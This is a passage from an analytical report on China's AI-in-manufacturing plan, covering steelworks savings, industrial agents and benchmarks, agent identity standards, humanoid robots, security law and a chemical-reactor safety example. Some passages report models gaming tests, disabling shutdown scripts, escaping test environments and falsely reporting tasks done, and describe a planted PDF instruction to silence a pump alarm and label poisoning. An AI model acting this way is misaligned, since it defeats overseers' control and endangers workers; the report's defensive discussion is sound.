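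A rough calculation with assumed prices suggests that savings in ironmaking could plausibly account for CCTV's figure of 200 million yuan, but savings from better cutting could not. If a steelworks makes 3 million tonnes a year, better cutting keeps 0.3% of the steel from becoming scrap, and good steel is worth 1,000 yuan a tonne more than scrap, the company gains 9 million yuan a year and would need 22 years to reach 200 million. If raw materials for ironmaking cost 1,500 yuan per tonne, a 3% cut saves 135 million yuan a year and reaches 200 million in about 18 months.

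The same calculation raises doubts about the wider claims. If 20 steelworks of that size each cut raw material costs by 3%, they would save 2.7 billion yuan in one year, over five times the total the newspaper reports. Either few of the companies use the ironmaking models, or only the best results reach 3% to 5%.

Even the gain from cutting isn't all due to AI. *型钢钢轧耦合智能定重控制研究* (2024) describes another mill that installed scales under the rollers to weigh every billet and used the readings to adjust an infrared length gauge. The mill's yield of usable steel rose considerably, though the abstract doesn't mention machine learning. Much of Changjiang Steel's improvement could have come from weighing the billets and applying the simple rule above.

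To find how much of the improvement comes from AI, the company would have to compare workers choosing the length, scales with the simple rule, and scales with the learned model. If the average weight error were 20 kilograms with the first, 6 with the second and 4 with the third, the learned model would account for 2 kilograms of the 16-kilogram reduction, or one-eighth. A caster usually produces several bars side by side from the same liquid steel, so engineers could use the simple rule on half of them and the model on the rest, then swap every week. That would remove the effect of different steel grades and crews.

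Ironmaking needs a different test, because a company can't split a blast furnace in two. The company could alternate periods with and without the model's recommendations, and record kilograms of ore and coke per tonne of iron, which don't change with market prices. It should also subtract the cost of sensors, computing and staff from any savings. The cutter's test, at least, would be cheap, because a system that weighs billets already collects most of the data.

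## Putting agents and robots to work in production

Most of the AI systems in Chinese steelworks predict a value or propose a setting, and a worker or ordinary control software does the rest. An industrial agent takes over more of the job by reading plant data, planning, calling other software and checking the result. Tasks 9 to 11 of the plan cover agents, the machine tools and robots they could run, and humanoid robots.

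### How an agent handles a machine fault

Suppose a workshop has two milling machines, and machine 2 breaks down at 10:00. Two jobs are waiting for it. Job A takes two hours and is due at 13:00, and job B takes three hours and is due at 18:00. Machine 1 will be free at 11:00, when it is scheduled to start job C, which takes four hours and is due at 17:00.

A predictive model might have warned of the breakdown, or it could estimate the repair time. An agent would go on to reorganise the work:

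1. It receives a fault code from machine 2 and looks up similar faults in the maintenance records. Those repairs usually took four hours, so the machine should be back at 14:00.
2. It reads the waiting orders from the factory's order-tracking software and finds out which jobs machine 1 can do, and whether the tools and materials are available.
3. It gives the jobs, machines and deadlines to scheduling software, which calculates a new timetable.
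4. It checks the timetable and sends it to a supervisor for approval.
5. It enters the approved timetable in the order-tracking software and sends a vehicle to bring the material for job A to machine 1.
6. It confirms that machine 1 has started job A, and keeps watching the repair.

| Timetable | Job A ends (due 13:00) | Job B ends (due 18:00) | Job C ends (due 17:00) | Total delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
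| Wait for the repair | 16:00 | 19:00 | 15:00 | 4 hours |
| Move job A to machine 1 | 13:00 | 17:00 | 17:00 | None |

If the mechanics report at 14:00 that they need two more hours, the agent runs the scheduling software again. Job B will now finish an hour late whatever the workshop does, so the most the agent can do is tell the sales staff in time for them to warn the customer.

The language model in such an agent reads and plans, while the scheduling software does the arithmetic. This division works well because the software reliably satisfies every constraint it receives, but it can't account for constraints the agent leaves out. If the agent omits that job A needs a clamp that fits only machine 2, the software could assign the job to another machine, and the new timetable would look correct but fail on the shop floor. A separate program should therefore check the timetable against the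 machine records, since the language model may overlook the clamp again.

### Agents in two factories

The telecoms equipment maker ZTE uses several agents to run an automated warehouse in Nanjing with more than 100,000 storage positions, Xinhua reports. At night, when nobody needs parts, one agent reads the next day's production orders and has the machines move frequently used materials closer to the production lines. The machines now travel 160,000 metres a month to pick materials, down from more than 400,000.

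The 60% figure may leave out the distance the machines travel at night to rearrange the stock. If it does, the savings in electricity and wear would be smaller than 60%, though production would still benefit because the machines would otherwise be idle at night. Ordinary optimisation software can also arrange a warehouse by expected demand, so it is unclear how much of the gain requires an agent.

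ZTE now has more than 80 agents at the site. Its supply chain agents alone process over 9 billion tokens a day. Tokens are the word fragments that language models read and write. Processing that many would cost about 3.3 million yuan a year at an assumed price of 1 yuan per million tokens, or about 33 million at 10 yuan.

CCTV reported a simpler use in a phone factory, where machines fit battery covers with a gap of no more than 0.05 millimetres on both sides. A camera guides each machine, and engineers used to spend four hours adjusting its settings. An agent now does this in two minutes by taking pictures and searching for the best position. The task suits an agent because it is short, the goal is easy to measure, and a bad guess only means taking another picture.

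Longer tasks are harder because errors accumulate. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and never corrects a mistake, it completes 90% of ten-step tasks but only 61% of 50-step tasks. It would need to get 99.9% of steps right to complete 95% of 50-step tasks. Checks between steps help a great deal if the agent can undo the mistakes it finds.

Zhong Xinlong, a researcher at the CCID research institute, told Xinhua that agents still aren't stable enough over long tasks for companies to use in their core operations, and that most firms' spending on them hasn't yet paid off. Even so, one survey found that the share of Chinese companies using agents rose from 17.3% at the end of 2024 to 40.3% in the first half of 2026. In a global survey by the accounting firm KPMG, 88% of companies had built agents into their systems, but only 24% had earned a return on the investment.

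### Benchmarks for maintenance agents

The best-known benchmark in this area is IBM's *AssetOpsBench* (Patel, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), which simulates a maintenance department with sensor data, failure records and work orders. It includes more than 140 questions of the kind a maintenance engineer might ask, and four specialised agents that a coordinating model can call on. Users have since submitted more than 500 agents. The benchmark has grown to 467 scenarios in six areas, according to *Knowledge Graphs as the Missing Data Layer for LLM-Based Industrial Asset Operations* (2026).

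For each question, the language model selects an agent, writes the request, reads the returned data and writes an answer. An engineer might ask whether a chiller that is losing efficiency needs cleaning. The model would have to fetch the chiller's temperatures, compare them with known failure patterns and look up when the chiller was last cleaned.

No model in the results IBM published in January 2026 reached 85 out of 100, the level IBM considers good enough for deployment. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did best, with about 68 for planning and 72 for execution. Accuracy also fell from 68% when one agent did the work to 47% when several had to cooperate. GPT-4.1 came out in April 2025, and newer models are much better at using tools, so these scores probably understate what a current agent can do.

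A factory can learn more from the types of error than from the scores. In about 31% of the failures IBM analysed, the agent did not recover properly after something went wrong, and in about 24% it reported work as finished when it was not. The second error is more dangerous in production. In the workshop example, the supervisor would believe that machine 1 had started job A while the material was still in the warehouse. The software should therefore check each step against machine data rather than rely on the agent's report.

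*Knowledge Graphs as the Missing Data Layer* traces many failures to the way the benchmark stores its data. Agents often fail when they have to count items across many documents, combine several sources, or work out connections between machines that no document states. A knowledge graph, a database of things and the links between them, would record directly that pump 3 supplies chiller 6. To count the pump's failures, the agent would write one query instead of reading hundreds of work orders.

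This suggests that a factory can improve its agents by organising its records, without waiting for a better model. The IBM benchmark keeps data in separate files to test how well agents cope by themselves, but a factory has no reason to make the job that hard. A more basic limit of the benchmark is that its agents mainly answer questions about simulated equipment, so a good score doesn't show that an agent can safely change a production schedule.

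### Protocols, identity and access

Task 11 requires work on the systems agents need to cooperate. If 20 agents each use 15 programs, developers may need up to 300 separate connections. With a common protocol, each agent and each program needs only one, for a total of 35.

Two American protocols already do part of this. Anthropic's Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects models to tools and data, and Google's Agent2Agent (A2A) lets agents pass tasks to each other. Zhu (2026) reports in *智能体互联网从概念走向落地* that China published its own standards, GB/Z 185-2026, because no international consensus had formed around such protocols and they didn't fully meet industry's needs. The GB/Z prefix marks the standards as guidance, so companies don't have to follow them.

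The seven standards came out in June 2026 and cover the overall architecture, identity codes, identity management, and how agents describe themselves, find each other, interact and call tools. In the workshop example, the scheduling agent would search for an agent that arranges transport, read a description of its abilities, check its identity and send it a request. The transport agent would then call the software that controls the vehicles.

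An identity check usually starts with a register that lists each agent's code, owner and public key. The receiving system sends the agent a random message, and the agent signs it with the matching secret key. The signature proves which agent is calling, but the factory must still decide what that agent may do. The transport agent, for example, may need permission to send a vehicle but not to change the timetable. Tight permissions also limit the damage if someone hijacks an agent.

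| What the plan orders | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Common protocols and interfaces | National guidance since June |
| Registration and identity checks | A national platform since November |
| Access rights | Some guidance on identity; detailed rules only for phones and similar devices |
| Agent app stores | Still an aim in MIIT's September software plan |
| Management by category and grade | Capability grades for consumer devices, but apparently none for factory agents |

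Agent registration has moved fastest. A national standards committee issued the first nodes for identity codes in July, according to Xinhua, and a platform for registering agents and looking up their identities opened on 4 November at the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen. Science and Technology Daily doesn't report how many agents have registered or whether any work in factories.

Two days later, MIIT issued a notice on devices that come with an agent installed. It covers the agent's permissions, data security and testing, and has app developers declare whether agents may use their apps. According to Xinhua, the notice applies to phones, tablets, wearables and similar devices. No comparable rules cover factory agents that can reschedule a production line.

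Grading is also biased towards consumer products. More than 100 devices, including phones, televisions and car cockpits, meet the "assistant" level of a national scale for AI devices, according to China Daily's *Policy to spur next-gen smart plants* (2026). The scale measures what a device can do, but a factory would also need grades for how much harm an agent could cause, with stricter tests for an agent that controls a furnace than for one that writes reports.

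Liability is another gap. Wu Hequan of the Chinese Academy of Engineering told the Wuzhen conference that responsibility is hard to assign because agents keep changing as they learn and can call other agents. Audit standards for agents would help a factory trace a mistake to a particular agent, but the standards body was still planning them in July. For now, 20 organisations, including CAICT, Huawei and Alibaba, have launched a voluntary convention on trust and connections between agents, Science and Technology Daily reports.

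### The "AI + Software" plan

MIIT added a second set of orders on agents in its "AI + Software" plan of September 2026. Some reports, including ChinaTechNews' *National 'AI Plus Software' Blueprint Promoted as China's State Council Accelerates Integration* (2026), date the plan to October, but *软件产业迎利好！* (Zhang, 2026) covered the ministry's press conference on the plan on 11 September.

The plan has four numerical targets for 2028:

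- AI programming tools and development platforms should reach 20,000 of the larger software companies.
- Software companies should complete 100 projects to upgrade their own work with AI.
- Developers should create 100 benchmark applications of agent software in key industries.
- China should incubate at least five high-quality open-source projects.

The plan calls for all key software to have AI built in by 2030. Manufacturing is only part of its scope, because it covers the whole software industry, which had revenue of 15.48 trillion yuan (about $2.3 trillion) in 2025.

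The passage most relevant to factories calls for industrial agents that are safe, reliable and "verifiable" in their behaviour. For example, an agent could record every request it makes to other software, and a separate program could check each request against fixed rules before allowing it. The plan also calls for agents that work with companies' existing software. This matters because few factories will replace a working order-tracking system to suit an agent.

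MIIT also wants app stores for agents and libraries of "skills", which are packages of instructions and tools for a particular job. For example, a supplier could package a procedure for diagnosing compressor faults for many agents to use. The plan asks for a review of each product before it enters a store, but this review can't show how an agent will behave with a particular factory's data and machines.

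Another aim is for software companies to sell "agents as a service". A factory might then pay for each schedule an agent produces instead of buying a licence. That would shift some of the risk of failure to the supplier, as long as the contract defines a usable schedule. At its October meeting in Hangzhou, MIIT told officials to speed up the software plan and build specialised industrial agents, according to TMTPost.

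### Counting to 1,000

CCTV reports that the authorities had selected and promoted more than 100 industrial agents in 2026 by late November. The target is 1,000 by the end of 2027. If the total was close to 100, they had been adding about nine a month and would have to add about 69 a month from then on.

How difficult that is depends on what counts as one agent. The phone factory has 260 workstations and has installed agents on 40% of its equipment. If that means about 40% of the stations have one agent each, the factory alone has about as many agents as the official national total. ZTE's site has more than 80. Officials are evidently counting something else, most likely products or model solutions that other firms can adopt.

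At the other extreme, CCTV Finance's *今年活跃智能体已达495万个！我国工业互联网体系化发展领跑全球* (2026) puts the number of active agents in China at 4.95 million. That figure includes office assistants and consumer products, but if only one in 1,000 of the agents worked in industry, China would already have nearly five times its target.

If a software company sells one maintenance product containing four agents to 50 factories, officials could count one product, four designs or 200 working agents. If they counted working agents, five such companies would meet the national target. A useful official count would give both the number of designs, which better reflects variety, and the number of agents at work, which better reflects use.

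The loose definition of an agent adds to the uncertainty. Xinhua and CCTV Finance both describe an agent as a system built on a large model, with memory and the ability to use tools. The billet-cutting system might not fit that description.

CCTV reported that MIIT gave instructions in October to develop agents cautiously and spread each one only once it has matured. This can be reconciled with MIIT's target, despite seeming to work against it, because the target is to "put out" 1,000 agents, which doesn't require them to spread widely. Still, officials who have to find about 900 more agents in 13 months have little incentive to reject many.

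MIIT hasn't defined maturity, and proving it takes longer than a typical trial. To show with 95% confidence that an agent makes a serious mistake in fewer than one task in 1,000, a factory needs about 3,000 tasks in a row without one. An agent that adjusts cameras could complete them in days. One that reschedules work after breakdowns would need about four years in a factory with two breakdowns a day. Engineers can shorten this by replaying past breakdowns in a simulation, but it will leave out some of what goes wrong on a real shop floor.

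### Machine tools and industrial robots

Task 9 calls for putting agents into machine tools and industrial robots, and for new AI-based numerical control systems. A numerical control system moves a cutting tool along a programmed path at a programmed speed. Programmers usually choose a speed that is safe for the hardest part of the cut, so the tool moves more slowly than necessary elsewhere.

An adaptive system measures the load on the motor that turns the tool and moves the tool faster when the load is light. At 500 millimetres a minute, a 2,000-millimetre cut takes four minutes. If the tool can go 30% faster over 60% of the path, the cut takes about 3 minutes 27 seconds, or 14% less. A rising load on identical parts can also mean the tool is wearing out. Machine tools had simple versions of this control long before large models, so a buyer should ask how much the AI adds.

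AI changes industrial robots mainly by letting them cope with variation. A conventional robot arm repeats a movement precisely but misses if a part is out of place. If a camera and a model locate the part, the software can correct the movement each time. China has many robots to upgrade. Its factories installed about 295,000 in 2024, more than the rest of the world combined, according to the International Federation of Robotics.

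On 20 October MIIT listed machine tools that adapt while cutting, flexible robots and built-in inspection among its priorities, and said it was drafting a new policy on smart manufacturing. It gave no targets for how many machines should have these features or how much they should improve output.

Mobile robots are most attractive where the work is dangerous. *淄博市8个项目入选山东省首批“人工智能+制造”名单* (Xu Xiaoyang, 2026) describes a planned system at Shandong Qifu New Material, a chemical company whose materials can explode and give off highly toxic gas. Workers inspect pipes on 12 levels every two hours, and some pipes are hard to reach. The company intends to use robots on overhead rails and on each floor, and agents to give early warning of leaks.

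The system is meant to replace 36 high-risk jobs in stages, and it doesn't require humanoid robots. The company has no results yet. Before the robots take over these jobs, the company will have to show that they find real leaks without too many false alarms and that their motors and batteries can't ignite the gas.

### Humanoid robots

The plan treats humanoid robots both as a product to develop and as a tool for factories. Task 10 calls for pilot bases, training grounds and benchmark production lines, and for priority use in typical manufacturing settings. At a training ground, people guide robots through tasks while software records the camera images and the robots' movements. A model then learns from these recordings to imitate the movements. If 100 robots each completed one demonstration a minute, a training ground could record 48,000 in an eight-hour day.

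There is little published evidence on performance, and most of it comes from manufacturers. UBTech, a Shenzhen company that supplies humanoids to car and electronics factories, told the Financial Times in early 2026 that its Walker S2 was 30% to 50% as productive as a human worker, and only in certain tasks, such as stacking boxes and checking quality. This figure is more useful than the number of robots delivered, because a factory can buy a robot for a demonstration or to collect data.

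The American company Figure has published the most detailed account of a long trial. In 2025 its robots loaded metal sheets for welding at a BMW plant in South Carolina. Figure reported that they ran for more than 1,250 hours, loaded over 90,000 parts and contributed to more than 30,000 cars. The job allowed 84 seconds for each cycle of three parts. At that pace, loading 90,000 parts takes 700 hours, so the robots must have spent much of the remaining time waiting or worked more slowly for part of the trial. Figure reported that the forearm failed most often, but did not publish the cost of the work or a comparison with a human doing the same job.

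A rough calculation shows why a humanoid robot's speed and uptime matter. Suppose the robot costs 300,000 yuan, lasts three years, needs 30,000 yuan of maintenance a year and works 300 days a year. Its annual cost is then 130,000 yuan. A worker who costs 100,000 yuan for 2,400 hours costs about 42 yuan an hour.

| Robot's speed compared with a worker | Cost of one worker-hour of output at 8 hours a day | At 20 hours a day |
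|---|---|---|
| 40% | 135 yuan | 54 yuan |
| 80% | 68 yuan | 27 yuan |

At these prices, the robot is cheaper than the worker only if it runs nearly all day and reaches at least 52% of human speed. The calculation leaves out the staff who supervise the robots and deal with their mistakes, so the real threshold is higher.

Humanoids also have to compete with other machines. Many car factories already use fixed robot arms to load metal sheets, and these don't need to balance or recharge. Humanoids make more sense where the work changes often and the workplace is designed for people, with stairs, narrow aisles and ordinary tools, although varied work also requires the most training.

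## Keeping industrial AI secure and reliable

An agent or robot that acts on a model's bad forecast can spoil a batch or injure a worker, whereas the forecast alone wastes someone's time. The plan addresses these risks in tasks 18 and 19 and in three points of the guide for firms, all of which use the Chinese word 安全, meaning both "safety" and "security".

### Safety and security

The Chinese word 安全 can mean safety (protection from accidents) or security (protection from deliberate harm), so CSET's translators had to choose each time. In the 2027 target for core technologies, it means a supply of chips and software that foreign governments can't cut off. In the phrase "coordinate development with security", it covers national security as a whole. In task 5, it means industrial safety, because AI is meant to warn of dangerous conditions on the production line.

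Task 18 deals mostly with threats from attackers. It calls for work on detecting deepfakes, protecting training data and spotting adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to fool a model. It also covers hallucinations, which are false outputs that a model presents confidently and can occur without any attacker.

The two meanings require different methods. A safety engineer can use years of records to estimate how often a valve sticks, but those records are little help in predicting when an attacker will jam it, because the attacker will choose the worst moment.

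### Tests, filters and supplier checks

MIIT encourages firms to test large models regularly for hallucination, accuracy and robustness. To test for hallucination, a plant could ask its AI maintenance assistant 500 questions, including 100 that the manuals don't answer, and count the made-up answers. Accuracy tests use past cases that weren't in the model's training data. To test robustness, engineers disturb the inputs, for instance by freezing a temperature reading or dimming the lights above a camera, and check that the output stays sensible.

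These tests cover only the conditions engineers think of. If 20 sensors can each fail in three ways, there are 60 single faults but 1,710 combinations of two, and few plants will try them all. An update from the supplier can also invalidate earlier results. Agents pose a newer problem. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), from the national committee for cybersecurity standards, notes that some models have recognised a test and hidden what they did to get a better result.

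The guide also recommends filtering both a model's inputs and its outputs. Suppose a PDF manual contains a hidden instruction for any AI that reads it to switch off a pump alarm. An input filter checks for such commands before the text reaches the agent, but may miss one that reads like ordinary maintenance advice. An output filter blocks settings outside a permitted range. If the range for a furnace is 1,600 to 1,700°C and the right setting is 1,620°C, a mistaken setting of 1,690°C still gets through.

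A plant protects its training data by restricting who can change it, recording every change and storing a digital fingerprint of each approved file. This guards against poisoning, in which an attacker plants false examples. Changing the labels on 500 of 200,000 inspection pictures, or 0.25%, might be enough to train a detector to pass any part with a certain mark on it, and would hardly affect its score on an ordinary accuracy test. Checking the fingerprint shows whether a file has changed since its approval, but not whether its labels were right.

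Supplier checks cover the model's origin, its known flaws and the supplier's security. A buyer can confirm that it downloaded the genuine version of an open-weight model, but nobody can reliably find a hidden backdoor by inspecting billions of parameters. In CCTV News's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), Wang Zhiwei, an official at a technical centre under the Cyberspace Administration, said that China still lacks routine professional testing for poisoned data, backdoors in open-source components and weak guardrails in models. Most factories would struggle to do this testing themselves.

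Once a model is running, the plant logs its actions and keeps checking it for drift. This works well when the plant can measure results quickly. If a coating fails only after two years outdoors, the plant will have sold two years of bad product before monitoring detects the problem. Sharing reports between firms helps, since another plant may have already seen the fault.

### The laws behind the guide

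The plan itself can't impose penalties, but the guide refers firms to rules that can.

| Rule | Who must do what | Penalties |
|---|---|---|
| Data Security Law (2021) | Firms that handle data must protect it and report incidents; holders of "important" data must also submit regular risk assessments | Usually 50,000 to 500,000 yuan; up to 2 million for serious results; up to 10 million for breaches of "core data" rules that harm national security |
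| Cybersecurity Law (amended version in force since January 2026) | Network operators, including factories with networks, must guard against attacks, keep logs for at least six months and prepare for incidents | 500,000 to 2 million yuan for serious damage, up to 10 million in the gravest cases; smaller fines for lesser breaches |
| Measures for grading industrial internet security (2024) | Connected manufacturers grade themselves on three levels and register; level 3 firms test their compliance every year, level 2 firms every two years | None of their own; officials can use the Cybersecurity Law |
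| AI ethics measures (2026) | AI developers must put risky projects through an ethics review | Mainly through other laws |

The amended Cybersecurity Law also allows fines of up to 1 million yuan on the person responsible, according to Mondaq's *China's Amended Cybersecurity Law Takes Effect*. The law's top fine for a company, about $1.5 million, applies when critical infrastructure loses its main function. That is a thirtieth of what Nanjing Steel reports saving in a year by using AI to mix its ores, so a large firm may worry more about an order to suspend business, which the Data Security Law permits. Laney Zhang (2026) explains in *China: Amended Cybersecurity Law Takes Effect* that Chinese authorities can now also sanction overseas parties, including foreign suppliers, for any activity that seriously endangers the country's cybersecurity.

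Lawmakers also added an article on AI, which Linklaters' *China's 2025 Cybersecurity Law Amendments* describes as supporting research, algorithms and computing power. The article also commits the state to ethics rules, risk monitoring and security oversight. These duties fall on officials, so factories have no new obligations until officials write more detailed rules. China's binding AI-specific rules mostly govern services to the public, such as recommendation feeds and synthetic video, according to a survey by Xie, Ren and Zhou (2026), *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析*.

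The ethics measures, which MIIT and nine other bodies published on 3 April 2026, reach further into industry. A developer's own ethics committee, or an outside service centre, carries out the first review. Experts appointed by the authorities must then check three kinds of project, according to 中国电子报 (China Electronics News). One is the development of highly autonomous decision systems for settings where safety or health is at risk, which could well include an AI that runs a chemical reactor. The experts have 30 days to respond, and the committee must normally review the project again at least every six months.

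The list refers to developing such systems, so the review may apply to a plant that builds its own but not to one that buys a finished product. In May, MIIT started a pilot programme for ethics reviews in provinces with national pilot zones for AI, Xinhua reported in *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026).

### An AI that runs a chemical reactor

In this invented example, a plant feeds an ingredient, B, into a reactor at 1,000 kilograms an hour. By the end of the batch the reactor holds 10 tonnes of liquid. The reaction gives off heat, and cooling water keeps the liquid at 60°C. Above 110°C the liquid starts to decompose into gas, which could burst the reactor. An AI adjusts the feed and the cooling to finish each batch sooner.

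The danger is B that hasn't reacted yet. Each kilogram will release 1,500 kilojoules, and it takes 20,000 kilojoules to warm 10 tonnes of this liquid by one degree. If the cooling fails and the feed stops:

final temperature = starting temperature + 0.075 × kilograms of unreacted B

At 60°C, about 500 kilograms of material are unreacted at any time. A cooling failure would heat the vessel to 97.5°C, which is alarming but safe.

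Now suppose the thermometer drifts and reads five degrees too high. The AI adds cooling until the display shows 60°C, but the liquid is at 55°C. The reaction runs a third slower, so unreacted B builds up to 750 kilograms. If the cooling fails now, the temperature reaches about 111°C. If the AI has also raised the feed by 20% to save time, 900 kilograms builds up and the temperature passes 122°C. The temperature display looks normal until the cooling fails, and a filter that allows a 20% change in feed would have passed every setting the AI chose.

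No attacker is involved, but one could produce the same result by tampering with the thermometer's signal. Older equipment that doesn't depend on the AI provides protection.

| Layer | Job in this reactor | What the AI may do |
|---|---|---|
| AI | Proposes feed and cooling | Adjust them within limits |
| Ordinary control system | Runs the valves, caps the feed at 1,050 kilograms an hour and returns to a fixed recipe if the AI fails | Send settings, but never change the limits |
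| Safety interlock with its own sensors and valves | Stops the feed if the liquid is below 57°C or above 70°C, the stirrer stops, or two thermometers disagree by more than two degrees | Nothing |
| Relief system | Releases pressure into a safe tank | Nothing |

The lower temperature limit is easy to overlook. An interlock that acts only at 70°C can stop more B from entering, but the B already in the vessel will keep reacting. To prevent B from building up, the plant must also stop feeding it when the liquid is too cold.

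Chinese regulators required controls of this kind long before the plan. Since 2009 they have kept a list of hazardous processes, such as nitration, that need automatic alarms and interlocks. The Work Safety Law also allows fines of up to 100 million yuan after the worst accidents, whether or not AI was involved. That is ten times the maximum fine under the Cybersecurity Law. For a chemical company, the risk of such a fine is probably the strongest legal reason to keep AI away from the interlocks.

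The plan leaves firms to decide when a person must approve the AI's decisions. In this plant, the AI could make small changes by itself within the range engineers have tested. A qualified operator should approve any change outside that range, any new raw material, any restart after an emergency stop, and any model update. Changing the limits or bypassing an interlock should require a formal safety review, with no role for the AI.

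Approval is a weak protection if people have to give it too often. An operator who receives 200 proposals in a 12-hour shift has 3.6 minutes for each and will soon accept them by habit. Rob Demain, who runs a British security company, warns in Industrial News' *CISA sets AI red lines for OT* that plants may bypass safety procedures when AI advice overrides manual checks. Approval is also too slow for an emergency such as a stopped stirrer, when the interlock has to act before anyone reads a message.

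### Grading and reporting risks in 2026

Task 19 calls for grading AI by risk and for guidelines on reporting and sharing information about AI risks in industry. Officials made much more progress on grading than on the guidelines.

| Scheme | What it grades | Levels | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIIT's industry standard YD/T 7173-2026 | Risks that a developer or user finds in an AI system | Four, from low to severe | In force since 1 November |
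| TC260's draft national standard | Applications of AI | Five, from low to extraordinarily major | Published for comment in July |
| Industrial internet measures | Firms | Three | In force since 2024 |

*推动AI强化安全治理能力，行业标准明确可问责性等八大维度* (Song, 2026) describes MIIT's standard, which CAICT drew up with 22 other organisations. Under the standard, a risk is low if it could cause a small financial loss, and severe if it could halt a firm's key business or leak critical data. The standard comes with a risk checklist and assessment forms. CAICT plans trials in finance and healthcare next, but Song doesn't mention any in manufacturing.

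TC260, which works under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration, grades an application's risk by considering where it is used, what task it does and how autonomous it is. Each grade combines the chance of harm with its severity, and the application as a whole takes the highest one. If the reactor's AI posed a "general" risk to computer systems but a "major" one to people nearby, the whole application would be "major". China Briefing, a business advisory publication, gives September 2027 as the deadline for comments, but this is probably a misprint for 2026, which would allow the usual 60 days. The standard will be voluntary, though state-owned buyers may write it into their tenders. TC260 has also started work on detailed security documents for finance, healthcare and broadcasting, but again not for manufacturing.

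So a chemical company could have one grade for itself and two for the same AI, on scales that don't match. It couldn't learn from any of these grades which systems may control equipment without approval.

MIIT doesn't appear to have published the reporting guidelines that the plan promised. Firms already have to report serious cybersecurity incidents under Cyberspace Administration rules in force since November 2025. Operators of critical infrastructure must report within one hour, and most other firms within four. A direct loss of 5 million yuan makes an incident reportable. Software faults can count, but an AI that spoils a few batches unnoticed probably wouldn't, and neither would a near miss like the drifting thermometer. Reports of near misses are the most useful to other plants because they arrive before anyone is hurt.

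In March, MIIT issued a warning about the open-source agent OpenClaw. It told users to give the agent as few permissions as possible, run it in isolation and check its components, according to the technology news site DoNews. The advice covered offices, software development, personal assistants and finance, and would apply equally well to factories.

### Risks the plan leaves out

The plan lists hallucinations, poisoned data, malicious commands, insecure suppliers and unexplainable models as risks. It doesn't mention that an AI might resist human control or that a robot might injure someone in a factory.

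The Cyberspace Administration and TC260 cover both. Framework 3.0 lists injury and physical damage from AI in industrial production, and failures that spread from one robot to a whole warehouse or production line. It also reports that some models disabled the script meant to shut them down, and others broke out of a test environment into real outside systems. On 1 September, Cyberspace Administration official Wang Lihong named extreme loss of control as one of the five main AI risks, TMTPost reported in *中央网信办：当前人工智能领域主要面临5方面安全风险挑战* (2026).

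The plan could have included these risks in December 2025. TC260's previous framework, published that September, already discussed loss of control. It also warned that extremists could use AI to learn how to make chemical and biological weapons, as China Daily reported. The omission is harder to excuse because the plan's sector guide promotes models that design molecules and find ways to synthesise drugs, and such models could also help someone design a poison.

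A manufacturer can follow the framework as well as the plan, but the framework isn't binding. The law scholar Wen Yuheng, interviewed in CCTV News's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), said regulators can still use it as a yardstick when they judge a company.

### Flexible rules and the pace of deployment

Task 19 encourages local officials to try "flexible governance mechanisms". Li Yangchun of the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies argues that regulatory sandboxes, where firms try new technology under supervision, leave room to make mistakes and correct them. He also wants the rules to change along with the technology. There is a good case for flexible rules in manufacturing, where AI does jobs as different as detecting scratches and controlling reactors. If one law applied the strictness needed for reactors to every system, many small firms would be kept from buying scratch detectors.

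Jiangsu has tried to tailor its security advice to different users. The provincial government's *Jiangsu Formulates New Guidelines for AI Application Security in the Manufacturing Sector* (2026) describes 60 security cases: nine entry-level, 20 basic and 31 advanced. A small firm can start with the entry-level cases.

The opposing worry is that factories are installing AI faster than anyone can test it. The plan sets targets for 1,000 agents and 500 application scenarios but none for tests passed or accidents avoided. CAICT's *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026) said that defences for AI were still exploratory and that testing was getting harder. Zhu and Sun (2026) report in *覆盖1000余个场景 工信部发布人工智能“产业导航图”* that when MIIT published a catalogue of more than 1,000 industrial uses of AI in October, experts warned that some companies were following the trend blindly.

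Flexible rules look reasonable for AI that only inspects or advises, because a mistake usually does little harm and a worker can catch it. The worry about testing is more convincing for agents that control equipment. Hazardous chemical plants must at least have interlocks, but many other factories have weaker protection and do not have to test an agent before connecting it. Officials could reduce the conflict by counting an agent towards the target of 1,000 only after an independent test, but they have announced no such condition so far.

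## Spreading AI across industry and paying for it

The plan depends on manufacturers copying uses of AI that have worked at other firms. Officials pick firms that have made AI work, publicise what they did and help other manufacturers repeat it. China Policy calls this a "benchmark-and-replicate" strategy.

### Choosing examples and finding suppliers

The process usually starts with a call for cases. In a 2024 call, MIIT invited applications from ten manufacturing industries, including steel, chemicals, cars and electronics, and from makers of chips, models and security tools. Provincial industry departments and large state-owned groups recommend candidates, and MIIT publishes the winners.

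State-owned groups do well in this system. They backed seven of the first 14 cases on the published list, and China National Offshore Oil Corporation recommended its own AI platform. China Policy finds that state firms and industry champions, such as Huawei and the battery maker CATL, dominate adoption. Although their cases are good evidence that a technology works, they are weak evidence that an ordinary firm could afford it, because most manufacturers lack comparable engineers, data and budgets.

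Finding 1,000 benchmark enterprises shouldn't be hard. MIIT's *关于开展2025年人工智能产业及赋能新型工业化创新任务揭榜挂帅工作的通知* (2025), a similar call for innovation projects, normally let each provincial-level authority recommend up to 50. China has 37 such authorities, counting five large cities and the Xinjiang Production and Construction Corps, so together they could recommend up to 1,850 projects. If MIIT chose benchmark enterprises the same way, it would need about 27 from each authority.

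The plan also orders an "In-Depth Tour", in which experts and AI companies visit industries and industrial parks to meet possible customers. CCTV reported that MIIT had organised nearly 30 of these events by mid-October 2026, connecting more than 5,000 firms. The figure doesn't show how many firms bought anything.

Few factories employ people who can adapt an AI model, so the plan relies on service providers to install it. Task 14 calls for providers that combine standard products with custom work, and for industry bodies to publish directories of the good ones. It also encourages telecoms operators and the digital subsidiaries of central state-owned groups to do this work. Those subsidiaries know their parents' factories well, but a parent that buys from its own subsidiary may not learn whether an outside provider would have done better.

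### Pilot bases

China had more than 30 national AI pilot bases by late November, according to CCTV, but many don't serve factories. Zhejiang Daily visited the six in its province, which cover medicine, earth science, robots, geographic data, petrochemicals and tourism. Only the robot and petrochemical bases have much to do with manufacturing.

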